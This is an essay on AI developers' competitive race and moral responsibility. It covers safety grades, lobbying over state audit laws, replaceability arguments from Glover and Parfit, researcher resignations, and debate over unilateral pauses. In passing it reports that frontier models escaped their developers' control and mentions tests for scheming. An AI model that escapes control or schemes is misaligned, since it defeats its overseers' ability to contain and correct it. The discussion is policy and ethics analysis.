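Companies seem to have some freedom, since one can earn a C+ while another gets an F. Meta and xAI were both chasing the same three leaders, but between December 2025 and July 2026 Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Being behind doesn't seem to explain that difference. It is the structural explanation in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the weakest teams take the fewest precautions because they can't be careful and still compete. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. At xAI the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking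 its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

The reviewers' evidence included model cards, also called system cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model. The reviewers judged Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research solid, and credited OpenAI for a broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. They found no data from xAI on its models' ability to do AI research.

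These grades are expert judgments, and the institute isn't neutral, since it organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The index also rewards companies for publishing documents, which may not describe what they do. But a newer tracker, which looks at the models themselves, supports the same conclusion. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, did worst.

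The American companies differ least on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. No company got more than a D+. Better reporting takes a developer little time, while a credible plan for control might mean waiting for research that nobody has done. We would expect this pattern if competition kept developers from taking slow precautions but left them free to decide whether to take quick ones. But the low grades may also reflect the difficulty of the technical problem, which a developer with no rivals might not have solved either.

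Some retreats look much more like the effect of shared pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone near a dangerous threshold, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. The four companies have very different leaders and still moved in the same direction, though each retreat probably made the next less embarrassing.

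All four also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Competition explains this less convincingly, because a company may want defense contracts simply for the money.

Differences between companies are evidence that they have a choice, but one company's greater caution doesn't necessarily make the world safer. If the most reckless player sets the level of danger for everyone, as in Polborn's model, xAI's F grade matters more than Anthropic's C+.

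### What developers know and what they disclose

Unlike tobacco executives, who publicly denied what their own staff had told them, AI executives warn about the general risk themselves, so nobody can accuse them of hiding it. They have also disclosed some specific failures. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face even though no disclosure rule covered it. Within days, Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes by their own models.

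Outsiders know much less about what the companies expect from their next models. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) quote the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said a friend at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and claimed to have inside information. Patel said that people who really believe this should publish the evidence. The remark concerns the kind of fact that governments would most want to know, but a single anonymous, second-hand remark doesn't prove concealment.

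The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, practices that make it harder to learn what its staff know. The government's case against the tobacco companies depended on internal documents. Nobody has searched AI developers' records as thoroughly, so the absence of a damning memo is only weak evidence in the developers' favor.

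The public evidence so far resembles Challenger more than tobacco. Developers set limits, then loosened their promises to stop at them as their models became more capable. The reviewers call this "moving goalposts", but each change could easily have looked reasonable to the people making it, as each decision about Challenger's boosters did.

But in one way the developers have less of an excuse than the engineers who kept approving the boosters. Those engineers didn't expect a catastrophe. Some of the developers' own researchers, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, say openly that AI could kill everyone, so they can't say they had stopped noticing the danger.

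### Lobbying over AI rules

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, was the first American law to require safety disclosures from frontier developers. OpenAI had opposed it, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. Eleven months later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed by extending it to models still in training or testing. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. The request doesn't show that lobbying created this gap in coverage.

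That same week, OpenAI was objecting to a proposal in Massachusetts. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), independent reviewers would examine leading developers' models at least every 120 days for risks of a disaster that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The public would see the findings, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

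OpenAI argues that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and that different rules in different states would cause confusion. It prefers the Illinois law, which requires a yearly outside audit. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, compares the Illinois audit to checking a car's brake lights and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart.

Fowler's comparison also shows why critics want more than Illinois requires. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures, but a company can rewrite its guidelines, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

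Competition among American developers can't explain OpenAI's objection, because the reviews would apply to its leading rivals too. A company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken should welcome a rule that slows everyone. So OpenAI must either think this is a bad rule or want to slow down less than its warnings suggest. Its point about cyber defense is serious, but it would be stronger if the findings could block a release.

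#### Alex Bores's charge

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, takes the less charitable view. In September, Axios quoted him on the "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that the company didn't have such a policy yet and called that "the big issue".

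Bores is right that OpenAI worked against the Massachusetts reviews while warning of danger. But OpenAI doesn't oppose every mandatory audit. It accepts the one in Illinois, and on September 15 it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal requirement. A company risks little by supporting a bill that is far from passing, so its conduct when a bill is close to becoming law is better evidence of its position.

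#### Money in the 2026 elections

Bores had personal reasons to distrust the industry. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by technology investors, spent $8.2 million opposing his unsuccessful run for Congress. That was more than a quarter of the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin say the group had spent by mid-October. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Hashim thinks it aimed to discourage AI regulation. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who announced the company's support for federal audits, helped found the group.

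Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, and he withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. On the other side, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 53. Hashim and Irwin aren't neutral about Leading the Future, and they say their outlet's reporting helped provoke the employees' objections. But the sums come mostly from official filings.

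This spending is good evidence of choice rather than competitive pressure. Nobody has to fund a campaign against regulation to keep up with Google, and people at rival companies funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

Developers now have more chances to show what they want. A Massachusetts proposal to require independent AI evals will die unless both chambers agree on it by January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House passed its version 148–2 without any rules for frontier AI. In Washington, three bills would let a federal regulator block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

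### Should the leader set the pace?

Supporting regulation doesn't prove good faith. Karpf argues that Amodei has only ever called for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, which went ahead in November. Karpf thinks the company leading in AI should not decide how fast the industry moves.

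Karpf's main example is Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and enforces this with heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that power behind them to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

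Pay is part of the problem. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators as much as Anthropic's engineers earn, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He would rather the government enforce the law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

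Karpf is persuasive about enforcement, and Anthropic's rewriting of its promise to pause supports him. His point about advantage is weaker, because any company that adopts a precaution early will gain when the law makes it compulsory, whatever its motives. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. The Massachusetts proposal partly meets this test, because outsiders would assess Anthropic's models independently of its own guidelines, but Anthropic could still build the next model whatever they found.

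### Would other people have done the same?

OpenAI came close to running the substitution test in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, had said publicly that he favored slowing AI down. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for jobs at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days.

This suggests that a chief executive who tried to slow OpenAI down might not have lasted long. But the employees were also defending a particular man, and many of them hoped to sell valuable shares. They might have treated a cautious leader differently if they had chosen him.

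Other decisions depended much more on the people who made them. Brockman didn't need to fund Leading the Future to keep OpenAI in the race, and he could withdraw the $25 million without putting the company behind its rivals. Despite competition, Anthropic supported the Massachusetts reviews, and Meta improved its safety framework while xAI's grade fell.

Replacing one chief executive probably wouldn't end the race, since four differently led companies have all backed away from promises to pause unilaterally. It could still change how well that company tests its models, how much it tells the public and whether it fights a law that would also bind its rivals. Pressure from rivals may explain why there is a race, but each company still chooses much of how it competes.

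## Whether competition excuses those who take part

If each company chooses much of how it competes, we can also ask whether it should compete at all. Explaining why it decided to compete doesn't answer that question. Knowing that a bank clerk stole because he was deep in debt helps us understand the theft but doesn't excuse it. The substitution test has the same limit, since a decision that most people would have made in the same position may still be wrong.

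Philosophers distinguish two ways to defend an act. A *justification* is a claim that the act was right in the circumstances, as when a driver runs a red light to get a dying passenger to the hospital. An *excuse* is a claim that the act was wrong but the person deserves less blame, perhaps because someone forced him at gunpoint. A chief executive who says that investors would have fired him for slowing down is offering an excuse, while one who says that a more reckless company would have taken the lead is offering a justification.

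The excuse is fairly weak for people who run AI companies. A threat excuses someone when he would have suffered something terrible by resisting it, and a chief executive who loses his job is still rich. Most frontier researchers can find other work too, though the excuse is stronger for an employee whose visa depends on the job. The justification is more serious, because it would hold even for someone who would lose nothing by refusing to take part.

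### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Written out in full, the justification has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. If we stay out, whoever builds it will be less careful than we would have been.
3. Our taking part makes the outcome better, even after counting the speed we add to the race.
4. It is permissible to take part in something dangerous if that makes the outcome better.

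Altman relied on the first premise, that AI is inevitable, when he proposed OpenAI to Musk. The premise is more plausible as a claim about this century than about the next three years. It also becomes truer as more people act on it, since each company founded on that belief adds to the number building AI.

The second premise depends on founders' judgment of their own trustworthiness, which they tend to overrate. The third doesn't follow from the first two. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still do harm by making them hurry, and in Polborn's model its extra caution alone doesn't lower the risk.

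The first premise is also in some tension with the third. A company is harmless only if rivals would have built equally dangerous models at about the same time without it, but it does good only if nobody else would have found its safety methods or set its example. Both conditions can hold, because investors pay for capable models more readily than for safety research. But a company that stresses how little it adds to the danger should explain why its contribution to safety isn't just as small.

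### Glover and Parfit on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examines a family of arguments that includes "if I don't do it, someone else will." He observes that most of us aren't inclined to take this argument very seriously, but that it is very hard to fault if we judge acts mainly by their consequences.

In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Taking the job looks right if judged by its consequences. Williams thought that judging it this way ignored George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh. Somebody who fears AI and has an offer from a frontier developer is in much the same position.

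A related argument is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story listed as the "Baked Bean Bandits" in Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the bowls are empty again. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. He calls this the Principle of Divisibility.

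The principle fits harms that build up gradually. If a thousand researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by nine hours, together they bring it forward by about a year. Other harms happen all at once when something crosses a threshold, as when one vote decides an election. In those cases only one contribution makes a difference, so each matters according to its chance of being that one. If AI becomes uncontrollable at some unknown level of capability, each advance has a chance of reaching that level.

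In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. Two AI developers are in a similar position if each says that the harm would happen anyway because of the other.

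But Parfit accepts the argument from replaceability in another case. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to raise the lift that would save them. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself, in which case a fifth person would take my place at the lift. Parfit says I should save the ten, even though a quarter share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, because the miners will be saved either way and the ten will die if I stay. "Someone else will do it" is a good reason here, because what counts is what my choice changes.

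The two cases differ in what the people involved could have done together. The rescuers do as well as they can if I leave, while the gunmen could both have chosen not to shoot. AI developers could also all pause, so Parfit's principle supports blaming them as a group if they don't. The principle is less help to a single company that is sure the others will go on. A careful developer also claims that its presence improves humanity's chances of survival, whereas neither gunman can say that his bullet improved the victim's.

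Glover also writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", an effect that the replaceability argument tends to leave out. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos didn't stop the bomb, but people who have left AI companies still cite it as an example.

Openly accepting the replaceability argument also has a drawback, because people would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behavior. One proposed solution, described in Pomona College's notes on Glover's paper, is to let only a few specialists know about the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite when they published their clauses about reckless rivals.

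### What happens to the risk when a company leaves

Some invented numbers show what the third premise depends on. As before, suppose the risk of disaster is 20% and each extra month of preparation lowers it by a third of a percentage point. Suppose the risk would be 26% with a less careful company in the lead. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises by 6 percentage points times the chance that a less careful company takes the lead, and falls by a third of a point for every month by which the race slows.

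| Chance that a less careful company takes the lead | Race slows by 1 month | Race slows by 6 months | Race slows by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | +0.3 points | −1.4 points | −3.4 points |
| **50%** | +2.7 points | +1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| **90%** | +5.1 points | +3.4 points | +1.4 points |

With these numbers, leaving makes the world safer only if it slows the race by more than 18 months multiplied by the chance of a worse leader. If that chance is 50%, leaving would have to slow the race by more than nine months.

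The companies whose exit would slow the frontier most are usually also the ones most likely to be replaced by a worse leader. If the leading company leaves, a worse one is more likely to take its place, but the frontier also loses its fastest company. If the seventh-best company leaves, probably neither the leader nor the pace changes. So it isn't obvious whether competition excuses either company for staying, and a company can't settle the question just by showing that its rivals are worse.

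The effect of a company leaving the race also depends on how it leaves. If Anthropic closed and its researchers and chips went to a less careful rival, the race might hardly slow. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, many of the staff were ready to go on building AI at Microsoft. If Anthropic instead stopped training more capable models but kept its staff working on safety, it would slow the race more and preserve more of the benefits it provides.

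### Are "the incentives" an excuse?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about their own profession. Yarkoni, in *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, complains that scientists who cut corners now admit it, blame the incentives and carry on. He gives the example of running six studies without reporting them. He doesn't deny that journals and universities reward bad practices, but he objects to treating this as a sufficient reason to go along with them.

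One of Yarkoni's arguments is that if incentives were an excuse, they would excuse anything. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who confessed to fabricating the data in more than 50 publications, said that he "did not withstand the pressure to score, to publish". His colleagues didn't accept this, since they faced the same pressure and didn't invent data. Yarkoni infers that scientists can resist the incentives when they think something is really wrong, so they can't claim to be helpless when it comes to smaller offences.

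Yarkoni adds that people who blame the incentives rarely know how much doing the right thing would hurt them. A student may think that integrity will end her career, when cutting corners might only raise her chance of a permanent post from 7% to 11%. Others plan to behave better once they are established. Yarkoni can think of at least half a dozen people who told him this, and as far as he knows, none of them meaningfully followed through. Once they have a first job, they still have to worry about getting tenure, and later about their students finding jobs.

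The essay had a mixed reception on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote a detailed critique of it there.

Yarkoni's comparison with Stapel proves less than he suggests, because pressure can excuse some acts even if it can't excuse all of them. Most people would forgive a doctoral student for sending a paper to a prestigious journal that charges readers, but not for inventing the data. How far pressure excuses an act depends on how much the person would have lost by refusing and how much harm the act did. Since the harm in AI might include everyone's death, even the prospect of a large personal loss wouldn't excuse much.

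Another weakness is that individual virtue may not change a field that selects against it. If every student who refuses to cut corners fails to get a job, all the professors will be people who cut corners. Alexander makes this argument in *Meditations on Moloch*. It is a good reason to change how universities hire, but it doesn't show that any particular student was right to cut corners.

Yarkoni is also mainly criticizing people who protect their own careers. A company that says a worse rival would take its place is making a claim about the effect on the world, and the comparison with Stapel doesn't refute that claim. The point about missing evidence does apply to AI developers. A developer that says it can't slow down should be able to estimate how many months or customers it would lose by delaying. Anthropic has stayed near the front despite the sacrifices that Amodei describes.

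### Two researchers at Anthropic

In September 2026, two researchers at Anthropic agreed about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about whether to stay. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

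*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Coxon's reasoning. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to develop AI this powerful.

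Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was "correct here" about the danger. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Stanciuc concludes that the exchange exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody at these companies thinks they can stop alone.

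That may describe a company, but Coxon did stop alone. Hubinger's reply that Anthropic is trying its best is a reason not to blame it for lacking a plan, but it doesn't explain why a company without a plan should keep going. Anthropic needs the argument about worse rivals to justify that.

Coxon and Hubinger may both have made the right choice, because they did different jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its general ability. Hubinger leads research on making models safe. Losing a pretraining researcher slows an AI company down a little, whereas losing a safety researcher makes it a little less careful. One person leaving has far smaller effects than a company leaving, but the benefits and harms shrink in the same proportion, so this doesn't change which is larger.

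Anthropic can also hire a replacement. If the replacement is as good and would otherwise have worked outside AI, the resignation doesn't slow AI development. If the replacement comes from another frontier developer, that developer has a vacancy to fill. Few people can do this work, so a resignation probably removes some fraction of a researcher from the field, though nobody has measured how much. Coxon's public warning might easily have mattered more than the loss of his work.

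### The dispute over stopping alone

That autumn more people were calling on AI researchers to follow Coxon's example, and Scott Alexander replied with an essay, *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition of SURA in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By that definition, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety and even if their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others continue.

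Alexander's own first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where it did without a pause. For those he wants a Plan C, and Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes how it would work:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over the ones that don't.
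2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their effort to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander argues that SURA gives up Plan C for a somewhat better chance at Plan A, and he doubts that it would improve even that chance. The people most likely to answer a call to quit are those who worry about alignment. If they all left, the careful companies would lose their most careful staff, while the careless ones would lose almost nobody. He thinks SURA makes sense only for someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless without a pause, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

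#### Mowshowitz and the burden of proof

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, argues instead that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He agrees that a pause may well fail and that the world should prepare for that, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But the world can prepare for both outcomes without every person doing so. Some people can quit and campaign while others stay and work on alignment.

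He also distinguishes full SURA, in which every worried researcher quits, from a few more researchers quitting and explaining why. Full SURA might well hurt Plan C. He can't be sure what a few more resignations would do, but he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C. Most people deciding whether to resign would be adding to the resignations only slightly, so this is a good answer to anyone who uses Alexander's essay as a reason to stay. It is a weaker answer to Alexander himself, who was objecting to the claim that *everyone* has a duty to leave.

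Alexander also attacked the version of a unilateral pause that is hardest to defend. Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause alone and resume if nobody followed.

#### Buterin and the good guys

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with the view of an American technology entrepreneur who wants his own side to win the AI race. He finds them almost identical in practice, though very different in tone. On both views, powerful AI is dangerous and one's own side are the good guys, so one's own side should build it first.

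Buterin uses one of Alexander's older essays to argue against him. In it, Alexander preferred logical debate to violence or rhetoric because debate works better for people who are right, while a punch works just as well for people who are wrong. Buterin thinks racing to build AI is like the punch. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He worries that in most conflicts, both sides may sincerely believe they are right.

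This objection has some force, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded by people who distrusted somebody already building AI. If five companies each think they are the most careful, all five will race, even though at least four of them are wrong.

Alexander can answer that everybody could follow his rule, which is to seek a joint pause and race only if others refuse. If every company and country followed it sincerely, they would pause. Buterin's objection is therefore less convincing as a test Plan C fails than as a warning about self-deception, since a company that profits from racing will find it easy to believe that the others have refused.

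#### Alexander's reply and Pace's analogies

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length Alexander's reply to Buterin. In it, Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he denies that people who tried for a bargain should then pressure the better side to surrender. For example, he votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs. And he stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

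Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what the better side is doing. In his first alternative, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. In another, Badistan is building enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can threaten everyone, and Thirdistan is racing to do the same first. He asks whether a government that had stopped the first group should reward the second or stop it too.

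Pace has identified a weakness in the analogies. A Ukrainian soldier isn't building something that might kill everyone by accident, and a vote for a Democrat doesn't become a disaster if the Democrat wins. Alexander's nuclear example comes closer, but a country can keep its missiles in their silos for decades and be fairly sure what they will do, whereas a company that wins the race to superintelligence might not control what it has built.

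But two of Pace's examples assume a government strong enough to stop both sides. A government that could stop every AI developer could impose a pause, which is what Alexander wants anyway. Plan C is for a world where nobody can or will do that. Pace's last example avoids this problem. In it, an AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Coxon and Hubinger had to answer much the same question.

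### What the two sides would have to settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with how replaceable the careful companies and their employees are. If rivals would have built the same models within weeks, a company's departure would barely slow AI, and the case for staying depends on how much safety research it does. If the company is months ahead of anyone else, its departure could slow AI considerably, but losing it would also do the most damage to Plan C.

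The odds of a joint pause matter as well. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the risk of disaster is 5% with a global pause and 30% without one, as long as the careful companies stay in the race. If there is a 10% chance of a pause, the overall risk is 27.5%. If a wave of resignations then weakens those companies and raises the risk without a pause to 40%, the resignations make the world safer only if they also raise the chance of a pause from 10% to at least 36%. If they raise the risk without a pause only to 32%, the chance of a pause needs to rise to at least 17%. So Alexander and Mowshowitz could agree on how likely a pause is and still disagree about resignations, because one pictures a mass exodus and the other a few more people leaving.

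People can work on both aligning AI and slowing it down. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated where money and effort should go, and each persuaded the other on many points.

#### How much is a lead worth?

Plan C assumes that a careful company will use any lead it has to take precautions. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives the economic argument for this. Monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it is some way ahead of its competitors. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company. He also thinks there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, so his argument is less suited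 to people who fear a disaster sooner.

*Racing to the Precipice* supports the idea that a larger lead lets the leader be safer, but in its model the leader can sometimes lower the risk by quitting. When all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. If three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader quits, the second team is ahead by 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%. If the second team quits instead, the leader is ahead by 1.1 and the risk falls to zero. But if the third team is at 1.1 instead of 0.5 and the leader quits, the second team is ahead by only 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

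All the teams in that model have the same values, so it leaves out the difference in character that Alexander cares about. But it shows that the gap between the top two teams can matter as much as who is first. A careful company in second place might do more good by dropping out than by closing in on the leader.

A lead also helps only if the company eventually uses it to slow down. Plan C requires the careful companies to stop racing just when they are closest to winning, so it relies on a promise to behave better later, like the promises of Yarkoni's colleagues. The companies' record on pausing is mixed. OpenAI briefly paused some training in August, but The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) noted when Coxon left that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause.

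#### Is it wrong whatever others do?

No estimate of probabilities would settle the remaining disagreement, because many people hold the deontological view that some acts are wrong even if they lead to a better result. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% implies more than 800 million expected deaths from AI, and almost nobody at risk has agreed to take that chance. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose such a risk will say that a company must not do so even to prevent a slightly larger one. Arthur Compton took a similar position when he preferred Nazi rule to a real chance of igniting the atmosphere. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but he thinks that building superintelligence under these conditions does seem evil on that view.

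Someone can condemn the work done at an AI company without thinking that everyone there is a bad person. A commenter on *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* is willing to call the work evil but says it depends whether a particular researcher is evil.

Following an absolute rule could leave more people dead. If a careful company cuts the risk from 26% to 20%, its withdrawal would lead to nearly 500 million more deaths on average, and those people didn't agree to that either. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire, knowing that the fire they start may spread, and few people think they should let a town burn to avoid starting a fire themselves.

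But firefighters act under public authority, follow rules that other people wrote, and answer for it if they burn down a house. A landowner who set such fires on his own judgment and sold the timber would find it much harder to defend himself, even if he was right about the wind. Coxon similarly complains that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Even if Anthropic is right that its presence lowers the risk, it has a reason to let outsiders check that claim and overrule the company.

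## What blame changes and what it leaves in place

Outsiders can rarely overrule a frontier developer, but they can blame it, and a company with a bad reputation loses staff, customers and allies in government. How much blame people deserve doesn't determine whether blaming them achieves anything. That depends on whom the blame hurts and what they would have to do to avoid it.

### Blame as a penalty on racing

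In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers each get 3 if both stay safe and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and leaves its rival with 1. Suppose that racing also damages a developer's reputation, which lowers its payoff by r. Against a safe rival, racing then yields 5 − r and staying safe yields 3, so staying safe is better if r is above 2. Against a racing rival, racing yields 2 − r and staying safe yields 1, so staying safe is better if r is above 1. If r is above 2, staying safe is therefore better whatever the rival does.

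| Cost of racing | Who bears it | What happens | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nobody | Both race | 2, 2 |
| **0.5** | Both | Both race | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **1.5** | Both | One stays safe, the other races | 1, 3.5 or 3.5, 1 |
| **2.5** | Both | Both stay safe | 3, 3 |
| **2.5** | A only | A stays safe, B races | 1, 5 |

When both developers face a penalty of 2.5 for racing, neither races, so neither incurs it. When only A faces it, A's payoff drops from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 5. It takes less blame to drive one developer out of the race than to stop both. A penalty r of just over 1 is enough to stop A, because B will race anyway, and A then gets 1 by holding back and 2 − r by racing.

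Blame works when it affects every serious competitor. If it affects only some, it can shift the lead to those who don't mind it. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, so it would lose staff if it gained a reputation for recklessness. A company whose employees don't share that worry would lose fewer people, and American critics have little influence over a developer in Hangzhou.

Blame has a larger effect if the developers are in an assurance game. In the earlier example of such a game, a developer needed to be more than 50% sure that its rival would stay safe before it did the same. A penalty of 0.5 for racing lowers that threshold to 25%, and a penalty above 1 makes staying safe the better choice whatever the rival does. Each developer also has more reason to trust a rival that would be blamed for racing.

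Blame gives a developer a reason to change only if it depends on what the developer does. If critics will condemn a company whether it races or not, and this lowers its payoff by 2.5 either way, racing is still better by 2 against a safe rival and by 1 against a racing one.

### What exposure has changed

Disapproval can affect behavior even when it carries no financial penalty. In a 2003 experiment by David Masclet and colleagues, people in groups of four could contribute to a common fund. In one version, players could send each other points that expressed disapproval and did nothing else. Contributions rose, although fines kept them high for longer.

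The clearest AI example is from May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, had refused to sign even though he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. Within days of the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce them.

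Kokotajlo's case also shows that blame, a selective incentive in Olson's sense, has its own free-rider problem. Everyone who wants OpenAI to behave better benefits when a former employee speaks up, but only the employee risks losing his shares.

Exposure has mostly changed things that companies could change without falling behind their competitors. OpenAI could drop the agreements without losing any time, and the same was true of Greg Brockman's withdrawn donation. Satisfying Jacob Coxon, who quit the industry over the danger, would set a developer back far more.

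Google's experience with Project Maven is closer to the last row of the table. In 2018 its employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video. Thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google said it would let the contract lapse, and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project, and the software company Palantir reportedly took over Google's part of the work. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but other companies were still willing to do the work.

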